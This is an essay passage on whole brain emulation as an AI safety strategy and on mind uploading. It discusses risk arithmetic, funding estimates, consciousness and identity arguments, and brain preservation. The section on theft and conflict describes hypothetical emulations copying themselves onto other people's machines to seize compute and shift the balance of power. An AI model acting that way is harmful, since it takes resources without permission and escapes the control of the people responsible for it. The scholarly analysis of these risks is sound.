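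The essay also warns against using machine learning to fill gaps in the biology, because training a system to be useful is much easier than training it to be human. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds, then become less human as its artificial learning rules took effect. Researchers could avoid the most dangerous knowledge by leaving out long-term learning, but the essay compares such a "one-minute-human" to a language model, which companies already have.

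Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* gives Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg's reply that emulation research need not help AI much, because copying a brain doesn't require understanding its algorithms. This is true in principle, but anyone with the tools to copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece and experiment on it. Some people in the field want to do that. Andregg's announcement lists discovering the brain's "intelligence algorithms" as one of three purposes of emulation.

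Past experience suggests that funding brain research would speed up AI only slightly. If neuroscience accounts for 3% of progress in AI, which is generous for recent years, and $100 million is 7% of a year's spending on the relevant brain research, then that money would bring advanced AI forward by about 18 hours (0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days). The essay responds that neuroscience has contributed little because it is not very advanced, and that a project close to success would contribute more. That is plausible, but the better AI becomes by other means, the less it can gain from studying the brain, so this objection is also weaker than it was.

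### Two dangerous transitions

If researchers emulated a whole human brain first, somebody could still build superhuman AI afterwards, and Bostrom expected mature AI to be the more powerful technology. The world would then have to survive two transitions, the arrival of emulations and later the arrival of AI. If AI came first, there might be only one.

Let *a* be the chance that superhuman AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives in a world without emulations. Let *e* be the chance that emulations cause one, and *b* the chance that AI does so in a world that already has emulations. Then:

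risk with emulation first = e + (1 − e) × b

The factor 1 − e is there because people face the danger from AI only if they have survived the emulations. Developing emulation first is safer if this total is below *a*.

The following probabilities are made up, to show how the comparison works. Suppose emulations carry a 10% risk:

| Risk from AI without emulations (a) | Emulation first is safer if it cuts the AI risk (b) to below |
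|---|---|
| 5% | Impossible |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 44% |

Someone who puts the AI risk at 20% has to believe that emulations would nearly halve it to think that developing them first is safer. At 50%, a modest reduction is enough. At 5%, no reduction is enough, because emulations would add more danger than they could remove. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without numbers. He thought emulations would probably make the arrival of AI safer, since they would be faster and more numerous than living people and so better able to control it. But he found it very unclear whether total risk would fall, and thought the strategy would appeal only to people who were quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI unaided.

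One argument for a low *e* is that emulation might change the world more slowly than AI would. Bostrom wasn't convinced. Katja Grace also doubts it in *Superintelligence 27*, her notes on that part of his book, because progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt.

Trying to develop emulation first looks less safe if the work might produce brain-inspired AI instead. Suppose the risk is 50% if AI comes first (*a*), 10% from emulation itself (*e*), and 25% from AI developed after emulation (*b*). Achieving emulation first then lowers the total risk to 32.5%. But if half of all serious attempts at emulation led instead to brain-inspired AI, with a 70% risk, the average risk of trying would be about 51%, slightly higher than the 50% risk of not trying.

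Timing matters even more. If an attempt has only a 2% chance of producing an emulation before superhuman AI, the expected gain falls from 17.5 percentage points to about a third of a point, even if brain-inspired AI poses no danger.

### Theft, conflict and unequal power

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If the price of computing halves every two years, running an emulation would cost about $40 an hour in the late 2040s, compared with $40,000 today, and a first success then could lead to millions of copies. More tentatively, they thought it might also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, which would let more emulations start at once.

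Eckersley and Sandberg also thought the safety of emulation would depend a lot on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processors. But if processing time is easy to steal, an emulation could copy itself onto other people's machines and use the copies to seize more, which could upset the balance of power between countries. Eckersley and Sandberg favored open research and free software if the computers could be kept secure. Otherwise, openness might make things worse.

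A thief might also steal the emulation, which would amount to kidnapping a copy of someone. At first this would be difficult. A two-petabyte emulation would take more than two weeks to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, and the thief would need thousands of chips to run it. If engineers later shrank an emulation to fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single chip, copying it over the same link would take about a minute.

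Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, described further dangers in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). A person with a dangerous personality might gain power through emulation. Rival groups of emulations might attack first because they feared each other. Competition might favor the most aggressive emulations, or those that made the most copies of themselves.

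He also expected emulations to turn wealth into power more directly than humans can. A billionaire who manages people badly will probably build an ineffective organization, however much they spend. An emulation could spend the money on copies of itself that shared its goals, so a thousand times the resources might bring a thousand times the capacity. Shulman's superorganisms are an extreme case. Choosing a kind person to copy would reduce some of these dangers, but others could still copy someone unkind.

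### Late, expensive and hard to check

Most arguments for developing emulation first date from when AI seemed far off. Emulation now looks likely to arrive too late to affect how people build the first superhuman AI. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, likewise predicts that emulations will come only in the distant future or after human-level AI, if at all.

Emulation would also be expensive. A company that wanted trusted human judgment during a dangerous few months could hire living experts for a small fraction of the price, and they wouldn't have to undergo a fatal brain scan.

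The emulation might also be an inaccurate copy of the original. Errors in the plasticity rules might not show for weeks, and the people running it would have to rule them out before relying on it for anything important.

Even a faithful copy might not be more trustworthy than an AI. Developers control how an AI learns, and they can study its internal workings and test it in thousands of situations. They could also record every neuron in an emulation and test many copies, but they have had far more practice with AI. But people know roughly what to expect from a human, and testing has not yet given them the same confidence about a much stranger mind.

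A more modest plan would use an emulation only as a working example of human values that researchers could study to improve other AI. This would require fewer copies. But language models have already learned a great deal about human values from what people have written, and researchers can interview living people without scanning them.

These problems would matter less if governments halted AI development long enough to build emulations and put them to work. Emulations could then help with safety before anyone made a more powerful AI. The halt would have to be strict, because companies would already have AI that was cheaper than emulations and easier to improve. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which governments ban anything more advanced than GPT-7, the leading model of 2030, but leave a loophole for brain emulation. Developers turn to emulation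 and soon hope to use it to build systems that go beyond GPT-7.

### What would $100 million buy?

A rough estimate from 2026 suggests that $100 million spent before human-level AI arrives would bring the first human brain emulation forward by only about nine days, mainly because AI could soon redo most of the earlier work.

Suppose human-level AI is five years away, and that other funders will spend $250 million on emulation by then. An extra $100 million would be a little under 30% of the total. If all that research saved one month once AI took over the work, the extra money would account for about 0.3 months. Over ten years, the research might save two months, but other funders would have spent about $600 million, so the extra money would be about 14% of the total and would again account for about 0.3 months.

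Those nine days would change the outcome only if the halt to AI development collapsed in the gap between the earlier date and the later one. Suppose emulation takes 12 months to build, and the halt has the same small chance, *h*, of collapsing each month. The chance that it collapses in that gap is roughly:

0.3 × h × e^(−12h)

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A very stable halt would outlast the delay anyway, and a very unstable one would collapse before emulations were ready. The chance peaks at 0.9%, when *h* is 1/12. The estimate uses 0.3% because a halt is unlikely to have exactly the worst degree of instability.

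It then puts the chance of a suitable halt at 1%, and assumes that having emulations in time would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points:

0.3% × 1% × 10% = 3 in a million

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that works out to 24,000 lives saved on average, at about $4,000 each. This would be cheap if the inputs were reliable, but the last two are little more than guesses.

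The nine-day estimate may be too low. It assumes that finding the rules neurons follow is the slowest part of the work and would require advanced AI. But a shortage of microscopes could also delay a human scan. For $100 million, engineers could probably develop the faster microscope that the cheaper scanning plans depend on and prepare it for mass production. If that saved three months instead of nine days, the benefit would be roughly ten times as large.

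The 1% is even less certain. It combines the chance that emulations would be useful for safety with the chance that countries would agree on a halt and keep to it. Putting each at a tenth gives 1%, but putting each at a third gives 11%, which together with the three months would raise the benefit to about 1 in 3,000. If emulations turned out to be no more trustworthy than AI, though, the ten-point reduction would disappear and the money would not have improved safety.

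Supporters can reply that the estimate covers only one way early research might help. If AI stalled for decades without a ban, emulation might come first anyway, and work done now would matter more. Governments might also agree to a halt more easily if early research gave them some idea of how it could end. And *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives, not completely safe.

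A halt would also free many of the chips that companies now use to develop AI, and those chips could run emulations. But living scientists would still cost far less, and they could start on the first day of the halt, with help from the AI that already existed. Emulations would add something new only if researchers could make them more intelligent than living people, and doing that with careful testing might take many more years.

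## Could people join a world of superintelligence by uploading?

In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers asks what place people could have in a world of superintelligent machines. He names four outcomes: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people and machines live apart, perhaps with one group inside a virtual world. In inferiority, they share a world, but the machines are far more capable. Chalmers doubts that sharing a world this way would work, because the machines would think so much faster, and he expects that it would make human lives less significant. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

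In much science fiction, machines improve while people stay the same. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, call this assumption the "Jetsons Fallacy", a term they take from the historian Michael Bess. It refers to the cartoon family who live in the future and have robots but still have ordinary brains.

Chalmers rather quickly rejects living as the machines' inferiors, though adults might live well that way if the machines were kind, as children do among more capable people who make most of the decisions. But anyone who wanted to be the machines' equal would eventually be limited by the brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and a skull has room for only so many of them. Even someone with computer implants would still be slowed by the biological parts. Chalmers concludes that people who want to match the machines will probably have to give up the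 biological brain altogether.

### Ways to upload

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes several ways to upload a person. In destructive uploading, technicians preserve a brain, slice and scan it, and build an emulation from the images. Nondestructive uploading would build the emulation from a scan that left the brain alive. In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place, perhaps sending signals by radio to a computer that does the neuron's work. Other devices do the same for the remaining neurons until the whole mind runs on the computer. A superintelligent AI might also reconstruct a dead person from records.

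Only destructive uploading has anything like a worked-out plan, but philosophers find gradual uploading easiest to accept as survival.

### Would an upload be conscious?

A person survives uploading in any sense worth having only if the upload is conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so an accurate enough emulation would be conscious. Biological theorists think it also depends on what the parts are made of. No instrument can detect consciousness, so measurement can't settle the disagreement. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but he points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

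His main argument for functionalism uses gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace one of Dave's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The neighboring neurons receive the same signals as before, so Dave behaves as before. The surgeons continue until no neurons are left. If the final system isn't conscious, Dave's consciousness must have disappeared along the way, either suddenly or gradually.

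A sudden loss would mean that a single neuron, or an even smaller part, made the difference between full consciousness and none. A gradual loss might leave Dave, halfway through, seeing only in gray while he described a red sunset with his usual enthusiasm and believed every word. Chalmers finds it very hard to accept that a mind working perfectly could be so wrong about its own experience, so he concludes that Dave most likely stays fully conscious throughout.

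Dave's own reports can't support this conclusion, because the chips would make him say the same things whether or not he felt anything. The argument rests on the judgment that nobody could be so badly mistaken. Some people with brain damage insist they can see after going blind, but they don't refute Chalmers, because part of their brain has stopped working while Dave's works as well as ever. Chalmers also predicts that doubts would fade once people had friends with partly replaced brains. They probably would, but that wouldn't be evidence that the doubts were wrong.

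Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who trained as a biologist, thinks conscious uploads are unlikely. John Danaher sets out and answers Pigliucci's objections in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Pigliucci first disputes the idea that the mind is a computation. He cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought that only some mental processes are computations and that consciousness isn't one of them. Danaher replies that this is an appeal to authority, since Pigliucci gives none of Fodor's reasons.

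Pigliucci also argues that people misread the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer can carry out any procedure a person could follow mechanically, step by step. The thesis doesn't imply that a computer can reproduce whatever any physical machine does, so it can't prove that a computer could reproduce a brain. Danaher answers, much as Chalmers answered Penrose, that a mind might run on some other kind of machine, but such a machine wouldn't help anyone who hoped to upload to an ordinary computer.

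Pigliucci's better-known objection is that a simulation lacks some properties of the real thing. For example, a computer model of photosynthesis makes no sugar. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but points out that a simulated computer really does compute. The question is whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing, and the photosynthesis example can't settle it. The replacement argument is meant to settle it, but it assumes that a chip can do everything relevant that a neuron does.

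Pigliucci doubts this assumption too. Neurons grow, form new synapses and release chemicals, and nobody has shown that silicon parts could do all of this. Danaher thinks this is Pigliucci's strongest argument. Engineers can build an artificial heart because they can measure everything a heart does from outside, but they can't measure consciousness that way. They therefore wouldn't know which features of a neuron they could safely leave out, and a copy that left out nothing would be another biological brain.

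In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang ties consciousness to energy-consuming processes in one particular physical system. On this view, copying the brain's organization can't transfer a person's consciousness to an upload. If the upload isn't conscious, its continued existence is worth nothing to the original person, and if it is, the consciousness belongs to the upload rather than to that person.

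Saad argues in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that a wide range of theories linking consciousness to biology fall far short of settling whether a machine could be conscious. For example, someone can hold that human pain is a certain state of neurons and still allow that pain in a machine would be a state of something else. The replacement argument therefore makes conscious uploads more likely than not, provided the emulation includes whatever matters for consciousness. An early emulation built on guesses about plasticity would carry a much greater risk of not being conscious.

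### Would it be you?

A perfect copy of you could be conscious without being you. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of experience. If someone killed Chalmers, he would be dead even if the twin lived on.

Suppose a clinic uploads Dave without harming his brain. Afterwards there are two people, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave, and that he keeps the house and the marriage. If so, DigiDave is somebody else, and it is hard to see how killing BioDave during the scan could change that. On this argument, destructive uploading kills the person and leaves a copy. Pigliucci reasons the same way and calls such uploading suicide or murder. Danaher objects that Chalmers had already made this argument, and that Pigliucci ignores gradual uploading.

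An optimist can reply that Dave survives as whoever most closely continues his life, which is BioDave if he is still alive and DigiDave if he isn't. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on whether a separate body is still alive. Chalmers prefers a reply based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of your brain into different bodies and both wake up. Parfit thought that neither would be strictly identical to you, but that you would have everything that matters in survival twice over. In the same way, Dave could survive as both BioDave and DigiDave, although a court would still have to decide which of them owned his property.

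Carboncopies questions why BioDave's opinion should count for more than DigiDave's. DigiDave also remembers walking into the clinic, and he is as sure that the procedure worked as BioDave is that it failed. Each would feel that way whichever of them was right, so neither man's confidence is much evidence that he is right.

Gradual uploading seems to lead to the opposite conclusion, that the person survives. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with working circuits every month for 100 months. He is surely still Dave after the first month. If each month's Dave is the same person as the last, the fully artificial Dave at the end is the same person who started. Anyone who denies this has to say that one small replacement killed him, or that he died gradually without anybody noticing. People's brains also replace their matter over the years, and nobody thinks that kills them.

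The surgeons could then work faster, taking hours, then minutes, then seconds. If speed makes no difference, Dave would also survive an instant replacement, which looks very much like destructive uploading. The two arguments can't both be sound, since one implies that Dave survives and the other that he dies.

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that the speed of replacement matters, or at least goes with something that does. If a garage replaces your car's parts one by one over the years, you still have the same car, but if it scraps every part overnight and assembles the same model from new ones, you have a new car. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object that lasts through time helps cause its own later states. He thinks gradual replacement preserves a great deal of this causation, while sudden replacement preserves little or none.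 On this view, a person could survive gradual replacement but not sudden replacement.

Weber is answering Wiley and Koene, who argued in 2016 that a person survives both gradual and all-at-once uploading or neither. They imagined replacing 1,000 neurons a second, which would take about 1,000 days, then speeding up the process until all the neurons changed at once. They thought any cutoff between survival and death along the way would be arbitrary. Weber points out that differences too small to matter individually can add up to one that does. This is true of cars, but it is less comforting for people, because calling a car "mostly the same one" loses nothing, while someone about to be uploaded wants to know whether they will wake up.

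Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that people would survive either kind of uploading. Destructive uploading could make a person vanish in Australia and appear in the United States without passing through anywhere in between, which they think objects can't do. Chalmers answers that universities and databases can move this way. Yale, for example, moved to New Haven, and it could have done so by decree, without crossing the ground in between. If a person is a physical system like any other, he sees no reason why a person couldn't move that way.

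Corabi and Schneider also argue that gradual uploading has the same problem at the moment when the computer assembles the data and the upload comes into being. Chalmers says there is no such moment, because a working mind exists throughout, first 99% biological, then 98%, and so on. Corabi and Schneider's other objection is that someone could gradually upload the same person to two places. Chalmers replies that each new part must work together with what remains of the brain. A second set of parts that only recorded the brain's activity would be a backup, and two sets that both controlled the brain would form one system. If the two sets later separated, the case would be like splitting a brain. Corabi and Schneider considered his replies and remained pessimistic.

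The replies answer the objections as stated, but they don't show that anyone survives uploading. Philosophers are also divided on whether you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and rebuilt it elsewhere. In the 2009 survey Shulman cited, 38% leaned toward survival and 31% toward death. Chalmers leans toward optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate before trying it. He would happily choose gradual uploading if it existed.

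Chalmers also takes seriously the possibility that there is no deep fact to discover. He suspects that, in that case, nobody has a special reason to care about their own future self, biological or uploaded, though he finds that concern impossible to give up. If people came to care about their uploads as they do about their future biological selves, uploading would be no worse than living until tomorrow.

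A decision about uploading also depends on what a person has to lose. A healthy 40-year-old who chose destructive uploading would risk perhaps forty years of life on a disputed argument, while someone with an hour to live would risk only that hour.

### What if you die before uploading exists?

Human emulation will probably arrive one to several years after superintelligence, if it arrives at all. About 60 million people die each year, so about 300 million would die during a five-year gap. Most people would then have to wait longer, until they could afford it. Anyone who died in the meantime could take part only if somebody had preserved their brain or could reconstruct them from records.

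*Afterlife* (Costandi, 2026) describes how companies preserve the dead. In standard cryonics, technicians replace the blood with antifreeze chemicals and cool the body to −196°C. If this works, the water in the tissue turns to a glass-like solid instead of forming ice crystals, which would tear the tissue. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges $28,000 to $45,000 and stores more than 250 people.

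A newer method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, pumps aldehydes into the brain to lock its proteins in place, then adds the antifreeze. The startup Nectome wants to use such a process to keep every synapse intact for a century or more. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, paid a $10,000 deposit in 2018 to join its waiting list. Aldehydes make reviving the brain itself much harder to imagine, but they suit uploading well, because the destructive scanning methods described earlier also begin by fixing the tissue chemically.

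Researchers can start preserving animals under deep anesthesia, while the heart is still beating. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) report in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* that the fine structure of the brain then remains clear under an electron microscope. As far as they know, no country allows this in people, so technicians must wait until the heart stops and a doctor declares death. By then, blood clots may block the preservative chemicals, and cells have begun to break down. Nobody has revived or uploaded a preserved person.

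In October 2025, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 334 US physicians through Sermo, an online platform for verified medical professionals. The sample included 150 primary care doctors, who received $28 each, and 184 other specialists, who received $43. The physicians imagined an elderly patient whose brain technicians preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest. Scans and biopsies showed that it was intact down to the synapses, with the important molecules in place. The median physician gave a 25.5% chance that the brain still held enough of the patient's memory and personality for revival to be possible someday. The physicians also answered questions about policy and ethics:

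| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is it plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival? | 27.9% | 47.0% |
| Should doctors be able to prescribe a drug against clots before death, to improve preservation? | 70.7% | 11.7% |
| After medically assisted dying, should preservation be legal once the heart has stopped? | 68% | 11.4% |
| Should it be legal to start once the patient is unconscious but before the heart stops? | 44.3% | 28.8% |
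| Could helping a patient get access to preservation be compassionate care? | 58.1% | 20.1% |

The question assumed an almost perfectly preserved brain, so the physicians' 25.5% estimate reflects doubts about whether structure is enough and whether anyone could ever use it, not the chance that preservation works in practice. Physicians also aren't experts on how brains store memories. In an earlier survey by the same team, neuroscientists gave a median of 40% to a similar question. *How likely is brain preservation to work* reports that this survey had 312 respondents.

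The team also has an interest in the subject. Emil Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, and Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing that people should abolish death. Some of the wording may have encouraged agreement, such as the question about compassionate care, which described a patient whose distress had eased greatly at the prospect of preservation. The survey is better evidence that many doctors would tolerate preservation than that preservation would work.

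Suppose you accept a 25% chance that a preserved brain keeps its contents, and give even odds to each of three further steps: that your preservation goes well, that somebody eventually uploads you, and that the upload is you. Multiplying these gives about 3%. In *How likely is brain preservation to work*, one of the organizers of the neuroscience survey warns against treating such chances as independent. If preserved structure does hold a person's memories, people will probably find that out, which would make the later steps more likely.

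Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence might reconstruct something close to the mind of a person whose brain no longer exists, by combining old brain scans, DNA, video, writings and the memories of friends. If Einstein were reconstructed this way, an optimist would see the result as Einstein waking from a long coma, while a pessimist would see it as a copy of him.

The records would probably leave a lot out. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 70 years produces about 2.5 gigabytes of text, while a brain's wiring diagram would fill about two million gigabytes. Much of that wiring is probably similar in everyone, and knowing how human brains work would narrow the possibilities. But memories that a person never mentioned or acted on might leave no trace in the records. Many slightly different people could have left the same records, and the AI would have to pick one.

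A superintelligence would also need a reason to reconstruct someone. Chalmers considers leaving money in a bank to pay for his reconstruction, but he doubts that the financial system would survive an intelligence explosion. He plans instead to write about uploading, hoping that somebody will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong."

### Could an upload keep up?

An upload would start out no more talented than the original person, though perhaps five times as fast. It would have to change a great deal to match superintelligent machines.

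Vinge argued in 1993 that a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, seem more like a repeating tape than a person. If it did grow, he thought, it might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign if it happened one component at a time and the person at each stage remembered and resembled the one before. But Schneider warns in Nautilus that after too many changes, the person who remains may not be you, even if chips can be conscious.

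Suppose an upload loses 1% of its remaining original memories and character with each year of its experience. After a century it would have about 37% of what it began with, and after 500 years less than 1%. Nobody can measure a person in percentages, but the calculation shows how small changes accumulate. Ordinary people change too, and a woman of eighty may share little with the girl she was at five. But an upload would have to change faster than she did to keep up with superintelligent machines.

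An upload running at five times human speed would take a century to live through those 500 years of experience. To make the same changes in five calendar years, it would have to fit them into 25 years of experience and lose about 18% of its original self in each of those 25 years. If it changed slowly enough for the process to feel like growing up, it would fall far behind machines that engineers can redesign at will.

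Someone who accepts Parfit's view could make two copies of themselves, let one grow more intelligent and keep the other unchanged. The first might eventually join the superintelligent machines. The unchanged copy would remember being the original person but would live among far more capable minds, the outcome Chalmers called inferiority.
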